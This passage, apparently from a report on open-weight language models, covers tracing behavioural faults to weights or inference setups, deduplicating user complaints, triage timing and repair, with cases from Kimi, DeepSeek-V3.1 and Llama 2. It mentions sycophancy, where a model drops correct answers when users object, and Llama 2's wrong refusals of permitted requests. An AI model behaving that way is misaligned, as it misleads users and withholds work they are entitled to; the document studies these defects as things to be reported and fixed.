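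A smaller group of failures came from messages with no text. vLLM converted the empty text into a list, which the template then printed into the prompt as if someone had typed it. Moonshot changed the template to handle lists.

vLLM was also discarding valid calls. Kimi labels each call with an identifier such as "functions.search:2", but when earlier messages contained a shorter form such as "search:0", the model sometimes imitated it. vLLM's parser looked for the full stop, failed to find it and threw the call away. Moonshot's own service avoids the problem by renaming old identifiers before the model sees them.

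After Moonshot's fixes, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007 without any change to the weights. (The account's text gives 971, but its results table and Moonshot's both give 1,007.) Among the 318 calls that still failed, the writer found some to tools that the request had not offered, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. These failures come from the model itself. Moonshot's customers never see them because a component of its service, the "Enforcer", blocks any tool not on offer. The official score of 100% is therefore partly due to the Enforcer. Anyone who compared vLLM only with the official service would have blamed vLLM for a defect in the weights.

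### Changing one component at a time

These cases suggest a procedure for finding the source of a fault:

1. Fix the prompts and the scoring rule, and measure the failure rate in the setup where the fault appeared.
2. Run the same prompts in the developer's reference setup: the official weights and template, with the recommended precision, settings and inference software.
3. If the failure rate drops, start from the reference setup and swap in one component of the user's setup at a time until the failures return.
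4. If the failure rate stays the same, read the finished prompt for mistakes and try a second inference program. If the fault survives both checks, it is probably in the weights.

The Kagi user who tested DeepSeek-R1's published weights did a small version of this.

The reference setup needs an exact description. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* sets a good standard. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, it lists the versions, settings and hardware that a behavioural report needs, as well as the programs that parse reasoning and tool calls.

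The developer's own paid service is a weaker reference because it may include extra components such as the Enforcer and can change without notice. *KBF* (2026), another method for checking providers, retested services against their own earlier answers. Over nine weeks, the error rate of one Qwen3.5 service rose from 1.7% to 7.8%, and the official service showed the same shift. When a maintainer tests an old complaint against such a service, the fault may have disappeared or appeared for unrelated reasons.

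Professional developers already work in roughly this way. Gu and colleagues studied 70 resolved faults in vLLM and SGLang that had lowered the quality of output without an error message. Switching settings and building a minimal example each featured in more than 60% of the cases, and comparison with another program in about half. Their own tool, Ekka, automates the comparison by looking at the numbers inside the model at each stage of the computation. It calculates:

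error ratio = distance of the suspect program from an exact reference ÷ distance of the ordinary reference from the exact one

The exact reference uses full precision, and the ordinary reference uses the same low precision as the suspect program. A ratio near 1 means the suspect program deviates no more than rounding would explain. If the ratio jumps at some stage and stays high, the fault is probably at that stage. If it stays near 1 throughout and the model still misbehaves, the maintainer has good reason to suspect the weights or the prompt. Ekka identified the right component on its first attempt in 80% of the test cases, at an average cost of about $30.

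Swapping components one at a time can mislead when a fault depends on two of them. Kimi's prompts were missing a marker because vLLM was strict about named options and Kimi's template function had not named one. Changing either would have fixed the problem, so the fault can't be assigned to just one of them. A difference from the reference can also be harmless. *DiFR* (2025) found that some providers of Llama 3.1 8B matched a reference more closely than others, but cautions that a benign choice of tokenizer or template could explain this.

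Customers of an inference provider can't swap its components. They can only compare outputs from several providers. This gives weaker evidence than a test on the reference setup, because the providers may all use the same faulty version of vLLM.

### How many runs a comparison takes

Each step compares two failure rates, and small differences take many runs to detect. Suppose a fault occurs in 2% of runs in the reference setup and 6% at a provider. A maintainer might accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting this one if it is real. The number of runs needed on each side is then

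*n* = [1.96 √(2 × 0.04 × 0.96) + 0.84 √(0.02 × 0.98 + 0.06 × 0.94)]² ÷ (0.06 − 0.02)² ≈ 376

The 0.04 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a 5% risk and an 80% chance. With 376 runs on each side, the maintainer can expect about 8 failures in the reference setup and 23 at the provider. With only 100 on each side, the test would miss the difference about 70% of the time. Telling 2% from 30%, a much larger difference, takes only about 26 runs on each side.

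Testing several components increases the risk of a false alarm. If five independent comparisons each carry a 5% risk, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Reducing the risk to 1% per comparison lowers the overall chance to about 5%, but raises the number of runs from 376 to 560.

Published tests are often too small to detect such differences. Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss on a benchmark of 198 questions and got average scores between 74% and 80%, but could not tell whether the settings had made any difference. Likewise, a maintainer who finds no significant difference in a small test has not ruled out a fault on the provider's side.

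### Blaming the wrong part

A developer who blames the weights for a provider's fault may waste months, as happened with Gemma 3 when the fault was in vLLM. The developer may also make the model worse. If a provider's system prompt causes wrong refusals and the developer retrains the model to refuse less, the model will be too compliant for everyone who runs it without that prompt.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real alignment defect as a setup problem. The defect then stays in every copy of the model, and the closed report may discourage the next person from filing one. This mistake is also harder to discover because a defect in the weights looks the same at every provider, while customers can identify one provider's fault by finding another provider where the model works.

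"Check your settings" is a sensible first reply to a complaint about garbled text, because setups often cause wrong output. The setup isn't always at fault, though, and DeepSeek reduced stray characters in V3.1 by releasing new weights. Setup is a poor first guess when the complaint is about flattery or a slanted account of history. The counts showing how often setups cause wrong output include almost no such complaints, and a rounding error or a broken parser is unlikely to produce fluent answers that all lean the same way. A system prompt or a provider's filter could produce them. The maintainer can check for the first by reading the finished prompt and for the second by running the published weights.

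The developer is usually better placed than the user to run that test, because large models need hardware that few users have. Testing can be worthwhile even if most complaints turn out to be setup problems. If only one alignment complaint in ten comes from the weights, testing all ten is still worthwhile as long as missing that defect would be worse than running ten tests.

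## Duplicate reports and how to count defects from them

Ten complaints on a model's page may describe ten different defects, or they may all describe the same one. In ordinary software projects, maintainers mark a repeat report as a duplicate and link it to a master report for that bug. This lets researchers count duplicates, but the result depends heavily on the counting rules.

### How common duplicates are, and what they add

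*GitBugs* (Patil, Tao and Jadon, 2025) collects bug reports from nine open-source projects. Duplicates made up 28.2% of the reports about the code editor VS Code, 27.6% for the email program Thunderbird and 21.7% for the browser Firefox. The share was only 2.5% for Spark and 2.0% for HBase, two systems for handling very large data sets. Programs with a mass audience may get more duplicates because more people run into each bug.

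In *Duplicate Bug Report Detection*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2022) estimated that only 7% of VS Code's reports were duplicates. They studied reports from 2018 to 2020. If the master report, which the duplicates refer to, was older than that, they made the oldest duplicate from the period the new master, so that report no longer counted as a duplicate. They also had to find duplicates on GitHub by searching comments for phrases such as "Duplicate of" followed by a number, which misses any duplicate that nobody marked. Even under these rules, one bug in Mozilla's software had 151 reports.

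In *Duplicate Bug Reports Considered Harmful . . . Really?*, Bettenburg, Premraj and colleagues (2008) asked what maintainers lose when they close duplicates and ignore the contents. Of 211,843 reports about Eclipse, a programming environment, 27,838 (13%) were duplicates of 16,511 master reports. The researchers merged each master report with its duplicates and counted what the duplicates added.

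| Average per master report | Master alone | With its duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Different operating systems | 1.00 | 1.63 |
| Different software versions | 0.93 | 1.41 |
| Different screenshots | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Stack traces with different code locations | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| Different files changed by suggested patches | 1.06 | 1.12 |

Bettenburg and colleagues also trained a program to predict which developer would fix a bug. Its first five suggestions included the right developer 51% of the time when it was trained on master reports alone, and 56% when duplicates were added. Neither test shows that duplicates speed up repairs, and the researchers accept that extra information can distract a developer. Duplicates also take time to read. *The bug report duplication problem*, a study of private and open-source projects, found that analysing a report sometimes took more than 20 minutes.

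Duplicate reports could be more useful to a model's maintainers than to Eclipse's. A second report of the same bad answer may come from a different inference provider, quantization or language. If the fault appears in several independent setups, the maintainers have some reason to suspect the weights before running any tests.

### How programs find duplicates

A common method turns each report into a vector, a list of numbers, using a language model trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The program then compares the new report's vector *a* with each older one *b*:

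similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The program ranks the older reports by this score, and a person reads the top few to decide whether any describes the same bug. When Patil and colleagues tried this with 300 reports, the ten highest-ranked candidates included 61% of the known duplicates. Zhang and colleagues found that a decade-old method based largely on matching words beat more recent neural networks on most of the six projects they studied.

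Language models can now do some of the reading needed to identify duplicates. *TianoForge* (Siavash, Boult and Moin, 2026) describes a system for firmware bugs that combines vector and keyword search to pick five possible matches for a report. A language model then decides whether any of them has the same root cause in the same part of the code.

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller et al., 2026) measured how accurately a language model can match bugs found by AI agents with bugs that maintainers later fixed. An automatic filter discarded 97.3% of 17,177 possible pairs. For each remaining pair, Gemini 3.5 Flash judged whether fixing the cause of one bug would also fix the other. On average, 98.8% of the pairs it accepted were among the 67 matches experts had confirmed, and it found 97.6% of those matches. But every bug description included a code snippet and line numbers, which complaints about a model's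 behaviour don't have.

*Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* (2025) points out that a language model judging duplicates can't identify one that the earlier search left off the list of candidates.

### Why similar words mislead for behaviour

These three reports are invented. The first two describe the same sycophancy defect, in which the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The third describes a wrong refusal.

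| Report | Setting | Text |
|---|---|---|
| A | Medical chat | "The model said my rash needed a doctor. I disagreed, and it said I was right." |
| B | Code review | "It flagged a race condition in my function. When I pushed back, the warning vanished." |
| C | Medical chat | "The model said my rash needed a doctor. I asked why, and it refused to explain." |

If we leave out common words such as "the" and "my" and count each remaining word once, A has seven words, B and C have eight each, and A shares five with C and none with B. The similarity of A and C is 5 ÷ √(7 × 8) ≈ 0.67, and that of A and B is 0. A program that compares words would wrongly match A with C and miss the match between A and B. Vectors from a language model should do better, because "disagreed" and "pushed back" are close in meaning. But A and B would probably still not match, since one is about rashes and the other about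 race conditions.

Ordinary bugs have a milder version of this problem. *Towards Understanding the Impacts of Textual Dissimilarity on Duplicate Bug Report Detection* (Jahan and Rahman, 2022) describes two duplicate reports about a mobile browser. One user complained that a toolbar disappeared on pages too short to scroll, the other that a text-selection marker was in the wrong place. The reports shared three keywords. For Firefox, a keyword search put the right report in its top 100 results for 58% of the most similarly worded duplicates and 47% of the least similarly worded. The gap is modest, but these reports at least named parts of the same program.

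Someone who reads A and B will see that they are similar, but may not be able to tell whether they share a cause. The tests used in *TianoForge* and *PROBE* both refer to a root cause, which for a code bug is a place in the code. The model might have learned to give way in medicine and in programming from different training examples, in which case fixing one problem might not fix the other. Until someone retrains the model, the maintainer can only group reports by what the model did wrong.

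The form of the report can help with that. If A and B each began with the claim "The model abandons correct answers when a user objects", a program could compare the claims and ignore the rash and the code. Jahan and Rahman found that 45% of the differently worded duplicates they read lacked steps to reproduce, compared with 13% of the similarly worded ones. This suggests that more complete reports may be easier to match, although the study doesn't test whether adding the missing parts would help.

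### One defect in many places

Open weights add a difficulty that Eclipse didn't have. Every copy of a model can inherit a defect in its weights, so users may report the same defect in at least five places, each of which suggests a different plausible but possibly wrong explanation.

| Where the user reports it | What the user may blame | A check that could link it to the original weights |
|---|---|---|
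| Original model's page | The developer's training | Run the developer's reference setup |
| Quantized copy's page | Lower precision | Run the unquantized weights |
| Page of a fine-tuned descendant (a copy that someone trained further) | The extra training | Run the model it started from |
| Inference software's tracker | The template or arithmetic | Run the same weights in another program |
| Inference provider's forum | A hidden prompt or filter | Run the published weights |

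If the same defect is reported once in each of five places, each maintainer sees an isolated complaint, and the developer sees a fifth of the evidence. Reports also appear on other products' forums, such as the thread *Deepseek3.1 bugs*, about stray characters from DeepSeek-V3.1, on the forum of the coding tool Cursor.

Marking all five as duplicates and closing four would also be a mistake. Eclipse's tracker had 55 reports titled "4.0 Porting Guide", and maintainers had marked only one as a duplicate, because people had filed them separately to reach different development teams. Reports about derived models may likewise share a cause, but new weights from the original developer don't repair a model that someone trained from the old ones. Maintainers should link such reports and keep each one open until the model it describes is fixed. Sending one report to all the recipients would make the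 link visible from the start.

No study appears to have measured how many alignment reports about open-weight models are duplicates. Liu and colleagues counted threads, not distinct defects. Yu and colleagues removed explicitly linked duplicates before counting failures, but reports on different sites would rarely have such links. Duplicate rates for VS Code and Firefox are a poor substitute because their users file far more reports and their maintainers routinely mark duplicates.

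### Duplicates as a count of users

The number of duplicate reports seems a natural measure of how many people a defect affects, but one person can file many of them. One Eclipse user, probably a tester, filed 40 reports of the same bug within a minute. Counting distinct reporters solves this problem, though the count still favours visible defects.

In the earlier invented comparison of a crash with a subtle deception, 12 of every 1,000 affected users reported the crash, but only one in 10,000 reported the deception. At those rates, 12 crash reports suggest about 1,000 affected users, while one deception report suggests about 10,000. A developer who ranked defects by number of duplicates would put the crash first, although the deception probably affects more people. Nobody knows the real reporting rates, so the developer can't just correct the counts. Duplicate counts are more reliable for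 comparing defects that are about equally visible, such as two wrong refusals.

### Estimating what nobody has reported

Duplicates also give information about defects still missing from the tracker. If most new reports repeat old ones, users have probably found most of what they are likely to report. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) estimates the chance that the next report describes a new defect by dividing the number of defects reported exactly once by the number of reports. If 10 of 50 reports each describe a defect that nobody else has mentioned, that chance is about 20%.

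They present this figure as an upper bound on the chance that the next user meets an undiscovered defect, but the bound holds only on average. In one of their simulations, with 20 equally common bugs and 25 encounters, the estimate was at least as high as the true value in just 53% of runs. The method also needs a record of what users encounter, such as automatic crash logs, and a flattering answer produces no crash log. On a public tracker, the figure therefore applies to the chance that the next report describes an undiscovered defect, rather than the chance that the next user meets one.

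Capture–recapture estimates the total number of defects from two channels. Ecologists developed it to count animals by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's GitHub tracker contains 30 distinct defects, a Reddit community has found 20, and 5 appear in both. Reddit found 5 of GitHub's 30, or one in six. If it also found one in six of all defects, its 20 imply a total of

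30 × 20 ÷ 5 = 120

Together, the two channels reported 30 + 20 − 5 = 45 distinct defects, so 75 would remain unreported. With only five matches, the estimate is imprecise. The Chapman formula, which corrects for small samples, gives (31 × 21 ÷ 6) − 1 ≈ 108, with a 95% interval from roughly 46 to 169.

Even that interval assumes that all defects are equally easy to find and that they are found independently in each channel. The next table, also invented, splits the defects into two groups by visibility.

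| | Defects | Found on GitHub | Found on Reddit | Expected in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to notice | 50 | 25 (50%) | 10 (20%) | 5 |
| Hard to notice | 500 | 5 (1%) | 10 (2%) | 0.1 |
| Total | 550 | 30 | 20 | 5.1 |

The maintainer would see almost the same data as before and estimate 30 × 20 ÷ 5.1 ≈ 118 defects, when there are really 550. The estimate is too low because both channels tend to find the same easy defects, and this large overlap makes each channel seem to have found a bigger share of the total than it has. Estimating the two groups separately gives the correct number of easy defects, 25 × 10 ÷ 5 = 50. It usually gives no estimate for the hard ones, because the two channels will usually have none in common and the formula would require dividing by zero.

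*PROBE* shows how much defects can differ in visibility, even in code. Paina and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna search the same software for bugs nine times. Other models found 87% of the maintainer-fixed bugs that all nine runs had found, but only 5% of those that no run had found. A developer who used two AI testers as the two channels would therefore greatly underestimate the number of defects. Users who copy complaints from Reddit to GitHub also lower the estimate.

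Other errors make the estimate too high. If the maintainer recognises only two of the five matches, because the other three look as different as reports A and B, the estimate rises from 120 to 300. It can also be too high if each channel specialises in one kind of defect. Users mostly report wrong refusals and hired testers may look mostly for harmful compliance, so the two lists could overlap very little even if each were nearly complete for its own kind.

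Software engineers have checked the method in controlled experiments. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes experiments by Briand and colleagues in which professionals inspected documents containing 15 to 29 known defects. Nobody has a full list of the defects in an open-weight model, and its length would depend on whether sycophancy in medicine and sycophancy in code review count as one defect or two.

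## Triage, response times and repair

After grouping the reports, a maintainer has to decide which defects to work on, reply to the people who reported them, and make changes. Researchers measure how long this takes in three ways, all starting when someone opens a report.

Time to first response depends on whose reply counts, and studies differ on this. *What Drives Issue Resolution Speed?* (2025), a study of GitHub projects for scientific workflow software, calls an issue ignored only if nobody responded. *How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?* (2023) looks for a reply from the repository's owner. On a model page, another user's guess would count as a response under the first definition but not the second. A bot's automatic message could also count as a response unless researchers filter it out.

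Time to closure runs until a person or a bot closes the report, while time to repair runs until a corrected version is available. Giger, Pinzger and Gall (2010), in *Predicting the Fix Time of Bugs*, measured time to repair up to the last time anyone changed a bug's status to "fixed", which allows for reopened bugs. Hugging Face discussions have no such status, so a researcher has to match them with release notes by hand to date a repair.

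### Why averages over closed reports mislead

A report that is still open has no closing time, so many studies leave it out. *Understanding Developer Pain Points in Federated Learning* (2026), about software for training one model across many devices, does this and gives that reason. The omission matters because the reports left out include the slowest ones. These five invented reports show how much difference it can make:

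| Report | Status when the study ends | Days from opening to closure, or to the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| A | Closed | 2 |
| B | Closed | 10 |
| C | Open | 20 |
| D | Closed | 40 |
| E | Open | 100 |

The three closed reports took 17 days on average, with a median of 10. But E has already been open for 100 days, and C has been open longer than either A or B.

A survival curve uses all five. It estimates the share of reports still open after a given number of days, and the usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, multiplies together the chances of getting past each closing day:

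share still open = product of (1 − reports closed that day ÷ reports under observation just before)

| Day | Under observation just before | Closed that day | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 40 | 2 | 1 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |

C counts as open on days 2 and 10, then drops out of the calculation because its status after day 20 is unknown. The curve first falls below 50% on day 40, so the estimated median is 40 days, four times the median of the closed reports. Five reports are far too few for a real estimate, but the same method applies to larger samples.

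The method assumes that reports like C will close at the same rate as other reports of the same age. This assumption is reasonable if C is open only because someone filed it recently, but it fails if the maintainers have since moved on to another model.

Averaging only over closed reports also makes a project look faster when its maintainer neglects old ones. If the maintainer closes E on day 101, the average rises from 17 days to 38, even though the project has now dealt with its oldest report.

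The scientific workflow study shows the size of the problem in real data. Its projects had closed 68.91% of 21,166 issues, with a median time of 18 days. Half of 68.91% is 34%, so only about a third of all the issues had closed within 18 days. (The true share is a little higher, because some of the open issues were less than 18 days old.)

Survival curves don't account for defects that never enter the data. Paina and colleagues found 2,445 bugs that were in the code when their study period began and that maintainers later fixed. They treat this as a lower bound, because a study that works backwards from fixes misses any bug that nobody fixes. They also measure time in bug-fixing commits (saved changes to the code) instead of days. A similar measure for models would count releases, since a defect in the weights can't go away until new weights come out.

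### Response times in ordinary software and AI projects

The time taken to close issues varies widely between ordinary software projects, so anyone who says that model developers are slower than software developers needs to specify which projects they are comparing. *G-Issue* (2026) reports that closing an issue took 57 days on average for Checkstyle, a tool that checks the style of Java code, 98 days for the data-processing system Hadoop, and 1,220 days for the Spring framework, where one issue took 15 years.

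Response and repair times also vary among machine-learning libraries. *Software issues report for bug fixing process* (2023) found that users waited at most 2 days for a first response in TensorFlow and at most 9 in scikit-learn. The average issue took 63 days to resolve in TensorFlow, 185 in scikit-learn, and even longer in the other libraries studied. A quick first response therefore doesn't mean that an issue will be fixed soon.

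Many reports get no answer. In the scientific workflow projects, nobody responded to 11% of all issues or to 36% of the open ones. In academic repositories, owners replied to fewer than half of the issues, often after more than three weeks. Research code may be the better comparison for a small laboratory's model, since its authors have usually moved on to the next paper.

In May 2026, Hugging Face listed 35 open entries on the page for DeepSeek-V3.1, and 16 of them (46%) had no reply, although the newest was already six months old. As a rough comparison, 36% of open issues in the workflow projects had no reply. The DeepSeek figure includes jokes and stray edits that need no answer, but a reply from any user counts as a response, so DeepSeek's staff answered at most 19 of the 35 entries.

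The closest measurements of repair times come from programs that use other people's models. *From Release to Adoption* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) compared 401 closed issues about such models with 401 other closed issues from the same projects. The model issues took 40 days to close on average, and the others took 26. The difference is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.047), and a single issue that took 1,260 days accounts for about 3 of the 40 days.

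Comparing kinds of model issue is more informative. Issues about performance and output quality took an average of 79 days to close. Those in this group about training and evaluation averaged 202 days, and requests to retrain a model to make it more accurate were the slowest of all. This fits the idea that a behavioural defect takes longer to repair than a crash. But the developers in this comparison are downstream and may be unable to retrain the model themselves, and the averages exclude issues that were still open. If retraining requests are also the most likely to stay open, the real gap is wider.

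### Which reports get attention

*Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Fixed* (Guo, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2010) studied bugs in Windows Vista and Windows 7. Microsoft was more likely to fix a bug if the person who reported it had a better reputation, or if the people handling it were on the same team and worked near each other. In a survey, Microsoft employees said the reporter's seniority and interpersonal skills also mattered.

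Reputation may partly reflect quality, because people whose earlier reports led to fixes probably write better ones. Either way, someone reporting sycophancy in an open-weight model for the first time is at a disadvantage. The reporter is often pseudonymous and unknown to the developers, has no record of useful reports and doesn't work near anyone who trains the model.

Many AI projects also don't use basic tools for sorting reports. *What Do Users Ask in Open-Source AI Repositories?* (2023) found that 8% of the AI repositories used labels and 6% assigned issues to a particular person, compared with 41% and 51% of the scientific workflow projects. Yet both groups had closed about two thirds of their issues, so the closure rate is a poor measure of whether anyone is sorting them. Without labels, a maintainer who wants to see every complaint about wrong refusals has to search for them by hand.

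Some projects leave part of the sorting to a stale bot, a program that marks inactive reports and closes them if nobody objects. *Understanding the Helpfulness of Stale Bot for Pull-based Development* (2023) followed 20 large open-source projects that adopted one. The projects closed more proposed edits in the first few months and reviewed them faster. The study also warns that relying on the bot alone may reduce engagement and drive contributors away. It covers only proposed edits, which may become useless once abandoned because the code around them has changed. A reported defect doesn't go away just because people stop discussing it.

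In January 2026, a user reported on vLLM's issue tracker that one combination of components gave incorrect responses (vLLM, 2026). By May, the issue had six comments and the labels "bug", "help wanted" and "stale", but nobody was assigned to it. The "stale" label accurately described the discussion but did not show whether the fault remained.

Stale bots work especially badly for behavioural reports. Confirming a fault that appears in 2% of answers takes many runs, and other users may have nothing to add until someone has done them. A reporter can keep the report open by commenting every few weeks, but this favours reports from persistent users over important reports. Maintainers can usually exempt reports with certain labels from the bot, but this again requires someone to have labelled them.

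Stale bots also distort the measurements. Suppose a bot closed report D in the earlier example. The closure curve stays the same, but D is still unrepaired, so the repair curve never falls below 60% and has no median. A researcher who counted every closure as a repair would report a median repair time of 40 days, even though most of the reports had not been repaired.

### Automated triage

Software engineers have long tried to predict which reports deserve attention. Guo and colleagues trained a statistical model on Windows Vista bugs and tested it on Windows 7. Microsoft fixed 68% of the bugs the model predicted it would fix, and the model identified 64% of all the bugs Microsoft fixed. Such a model's predictions follow past decisions about what to fix. If a developer has always ignored complaints about flattery, the model will predict that the next one won't lead to a fix, and a maintainer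 who uses that prediction to set priorities will make it come true.

Language models can instead read the report and judge how serious the problem is. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested this on security reports from Huntr, a platform that pays outsiders for finding vulnerabilities in AI software. It used 240 reports for which the software's maintainers and the reporter had agreed on a severity score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CVSS uses a fixed formula to turn eight judgements about a vulnerability, such as whether an attacker needs a password, into a score from 0 to 10. Each score corresponds to a level from "none" to "critical".

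Eight language models rated the reports under several kinds of prompt:

| Method | Correct severity level |
|---|---|
| Always answer "medium" | 39.17% |
| Word counts with a conventional classifier, best version | 42.92% |
| Best language model and prompt | 49.58% |
| Best model after further training on other reports | 56.25% |

The best prompt got 119 of the 240 reports right, 25 more than answering "medium" every time would have. The figure for further training is biased upward, because Feng and colleagues chose the training settings using the same 240 reports.

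Most of the errors overstated severity. With every model and prompt, the predicted score was too high for at least 45% of the reports, and in the worst case for 91%. When the prompt included an example, no model correctly classified more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. These errors disrupt the order of a queue more than random errors would, because they move minor reports up among the serious ones.

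Feng and colleagues traced the inflation to three patterns in the models' ratings. First, the models scored possible harm as if it had happened. In one case, a flaw let an attacker overwrite files, and the report mentioned what else an attacker might then do. Every model that gave a usable rating scored the flaw as a serious leak of confidential data, although the agreed rating was no leak. Second, the models confused the size of the damage with the separate question of which security boundary an attack crosses. Third, when a report left something out, they scored it as if the worst case were true. This third pattern helps explain why they missed the low-severity reports, since a low rating requires confidence that nothing worse is possible.

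Most of the eight models are old for late 2026, so current ones may well do better. A small test with Claude Opus 5.5 suggests that some of the difficulty will remain. The model inferred from a report about changing an account's email address without a password that an attacker could take over the account, which the reporter had not claimed, and gave a score of 6.1. The score fell to 4.2 when the same report separated what the reporter had observed from what they feared. But the two published ratings of that flaw were 3.5 and 8.1, and published ratings differed for three of the four reports in this test. Some of the apparent errors in the main study may therefore be reasonable differences of opinion.

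Complaints about a model's behaviour would probably be harder to rate because they have no accepted equivalent of CVSS, and their importance depends on how often the fault occurs as well as how bad it is. Users may also speculate about consequences. A user who writes that a flattering model "could persuade someone to stop taking their medication" may be right, but a program that reads "could" as "did" would rank the complaint alongside a documented injury. The study covers only security, so nobody knows whether errors in rating these complaints would run in the same direction. A cautious first use would be for a program to label reports by subject and list what they leave out, while a person decides which to pursue.

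### Stray characters in DeepSeek-V3.1

DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025. Within weeks, a user called DingzhenPearl opened a thread on the model's Hugging Face page titled "Have you guys noticed this "极""极""extreme"problem?" The model was inserting the character 极, which means "extreme", where it didn't belong. Six users marked their agreement on the thread, and one replied. Users also complained on Cursor's forum.

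On 22 September, about a month after V3.1, DeepSeek (2025) announced V3.1-Terminus, an update it said was "addressing key user feedback". The first improvement listed was "fewer CN/EN mix-ups & no more random chars". DeepSeek's model card describes the change more cautiously, as *reducing* mixed Chinese and English text and "occasional abnormal characters". The card's wording is safer, because even a long run of clean answers can't rule out a rare fault, and DeepSeek published no failure rate from before or after the change.

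Neither document gives a cause, and users could only guess. *Glitch Token Issue in DeepSeek-R1-0528-AWQ* (alexchenyu) describes the same character appearing in English text from a quantized copy of an older DeepSeek model, usually after prompts of more than 50,000 tokens. The reporter suspected that quantization had caused a mismatch between the model's tokens and its tokenizer. Clearing caches and matching the tokenizer version didn't help, and the reporter had not tried the unquantized weights, which would have tested the theory.

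DeepSeek addressed the V3.1 fault with new official weights, so third-party quantization is an unlikely cause. The fault probably came from something the model learned in training, but the fix doesn't show what that was. It also doesn't show whether the two models had the same fault, since different causes can produce the same wrong character.

It is also unclear which feedback DeepSeek acted on, because in its announcement it thanked users in general and didn't name any thread. DeepSeek runs the model in its own app and could have found the fault there, or learned of it from paying customers. The public reports described the right problem before DeepSeek fixed it, but this doesn't prove that they led to the repair.

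An issue can stay open long after the developer has released a repair. In this case, DeepSeek released one within about a month of V3.1, but the thread was still open in May 2026. A study of closing times would count it as an unresolved report more than seven months old.

This was a behavioural defect, not an alignment defect, because a stray Chinese character in an English sentence does not express values or deceive anyone. It is also among the easiest defects to notice in a model's output, especially in code, where one wrong character can stop the program from running. The developer's quick response is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a report of sycophancy.

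### From an alignment complaint to new weights

smile1030's complaint about censorship was on the same Hugging Face page. It drew 13 replies, against one for the stray character, and it too was still open in May 2026. The Terminus announcement lists improvements in language consistency and in agents for coding and searching, and doesn't mention censorship. If DeepSeek intends the behaviour, no number of replies would have made it a defect to repair. The length of a thread is clearly a poor guide to what a developer will change.

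Llama 2's wrong refusals come closer to a complete case, since Meta acknowledged the complaints and Llama 3 refused less. But there is no known link between a particular report and the training. A company that has heard the same complaint from journalists, customers and its own staff may not know which of them led it to make the change.

Fully tracing a repair to a public report would need the report with its prompts, a reply from the developer accepting it, and new weights tested on those same prompts. Developers could provide this with little effort by citing the reports in their release notes, as llama.cpp did when it named the issue that its template fix resolved. Without such citations, outsiders can't tell whether a developer used the tracker or happened to fix the same problem.

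### Ways to repair a model

A developer who accepts a behavioural report can respond in several ways, from editing a sentence to training a new model.

| Repair | Who gets it | Main cost | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the defect to the model card | People who read the card | Almost none | The model still misbehaves |
| Correct the chat template | New downloads that use the official template | Testing many conversation formats | Prompts that already worked may change |
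| Recommend a system prompt | Users who adopt it | A longer prompt in every conversation | Other answers shift too, and users can delete it |
| Train the weights further | People who download the new weights | Data, computing and a full round of tests | Any answer may change |
| Wait for the next release | People who move to the new model | Months of delay | The new model may have other defects |

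The easiest repair that works depends on the cause. Correcting the template is the right response to a template fault, but it can't remove a habit the model learned in training. A system prompt can suppress such a habit, but it may suppress too much. Meta's cautious default prompt for Llama 2 made wrong refusals more common, and a prompt telling a model not to flatter people could make it needlessly harsh.

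Users can sometimes hide a defect themselves. Someone who writes only in English could set the inference software never to pick the token for 极. The setting wouldn't suit Chinese speakers, who need the character, and the model would still reach points where it is likely to produce something senseless.

Further training is the only repair in the table that can remove a defect from the existing model, and DeepSeek's update shows why developers hesitate to use it. The model card compares V3.1 and Terminus on 12 tests. Nine scores rose, including one for browsing the web, from 30.0 to 38.5. Three fell, including a competitive programming rating, from 2091 to 2046, and a Chinese-language browsing test, from 49.2 to 45.0. The effort to stop the model mixing Chinese and English may have caused the last drop, but DeepSeek also improved the agents and changed the search agent's template and tools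 in the same update, so readers can't tell from the scores which change had which effect. Small differences may also be chance.

None of the 12 tests measures stray characters or mixed languages, so anyone deciding whether to switch can see how the update changed programming scores but not how well it fixed the fault users had complained about. Publishing the failure rate on a fixed set of prompts before and after the update would have shown this.

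Developers tend to save up repairs and release them together because each new set of weights needs so much testing. Two users had asked on the page for DeepSeek's V3.1 why certain scaling values in the weight files contained digits that don't fit the intended number format. In the Terminus model card, DeepSeek confirmed that some of the model's parameters don't fit the format, called this "a known issue" and promised to correct it in future releases. DeepSeek postponed the correction even though it knew exactly which numbers were wrong and had new weights ready to publish. A vaguer complaint about the model's honesty will probably take at least as long to address.

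Liu and colleagues cite an analysis of Hugging Face which found that maintenance there is mainly "perfective", a software engineering term for improving a product rather than correcting its faults. If that holds for large language models, users will receive most repairs in a better model rather than as corrections to the one they have.

### Why old copies keep the defect

A developer can repair a hosted model for all its users at once. TechNode reported that the Terminus update went live on DeepSeek's app, website and API, so customers there didn't need to do anything. People who run the weights themselves had to learn about the update, download hundreds of gigabytes and test their software again.

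DeepSeek published Terminus on a new page and left the old one in place, so a program that downloads "DeepSeek-V3.1" by name still gets the faulty weights. DeepSeek still offered them in September 2026, a year after the repair, and NVIDIA still listed V3.1 on its model site in April 2026. Around October 2025, after Terminus came out, someone opened a thread on the V3.1 page about garbled output during complex tool calls. This may be a different fault, and nobody had replied by May 2026.

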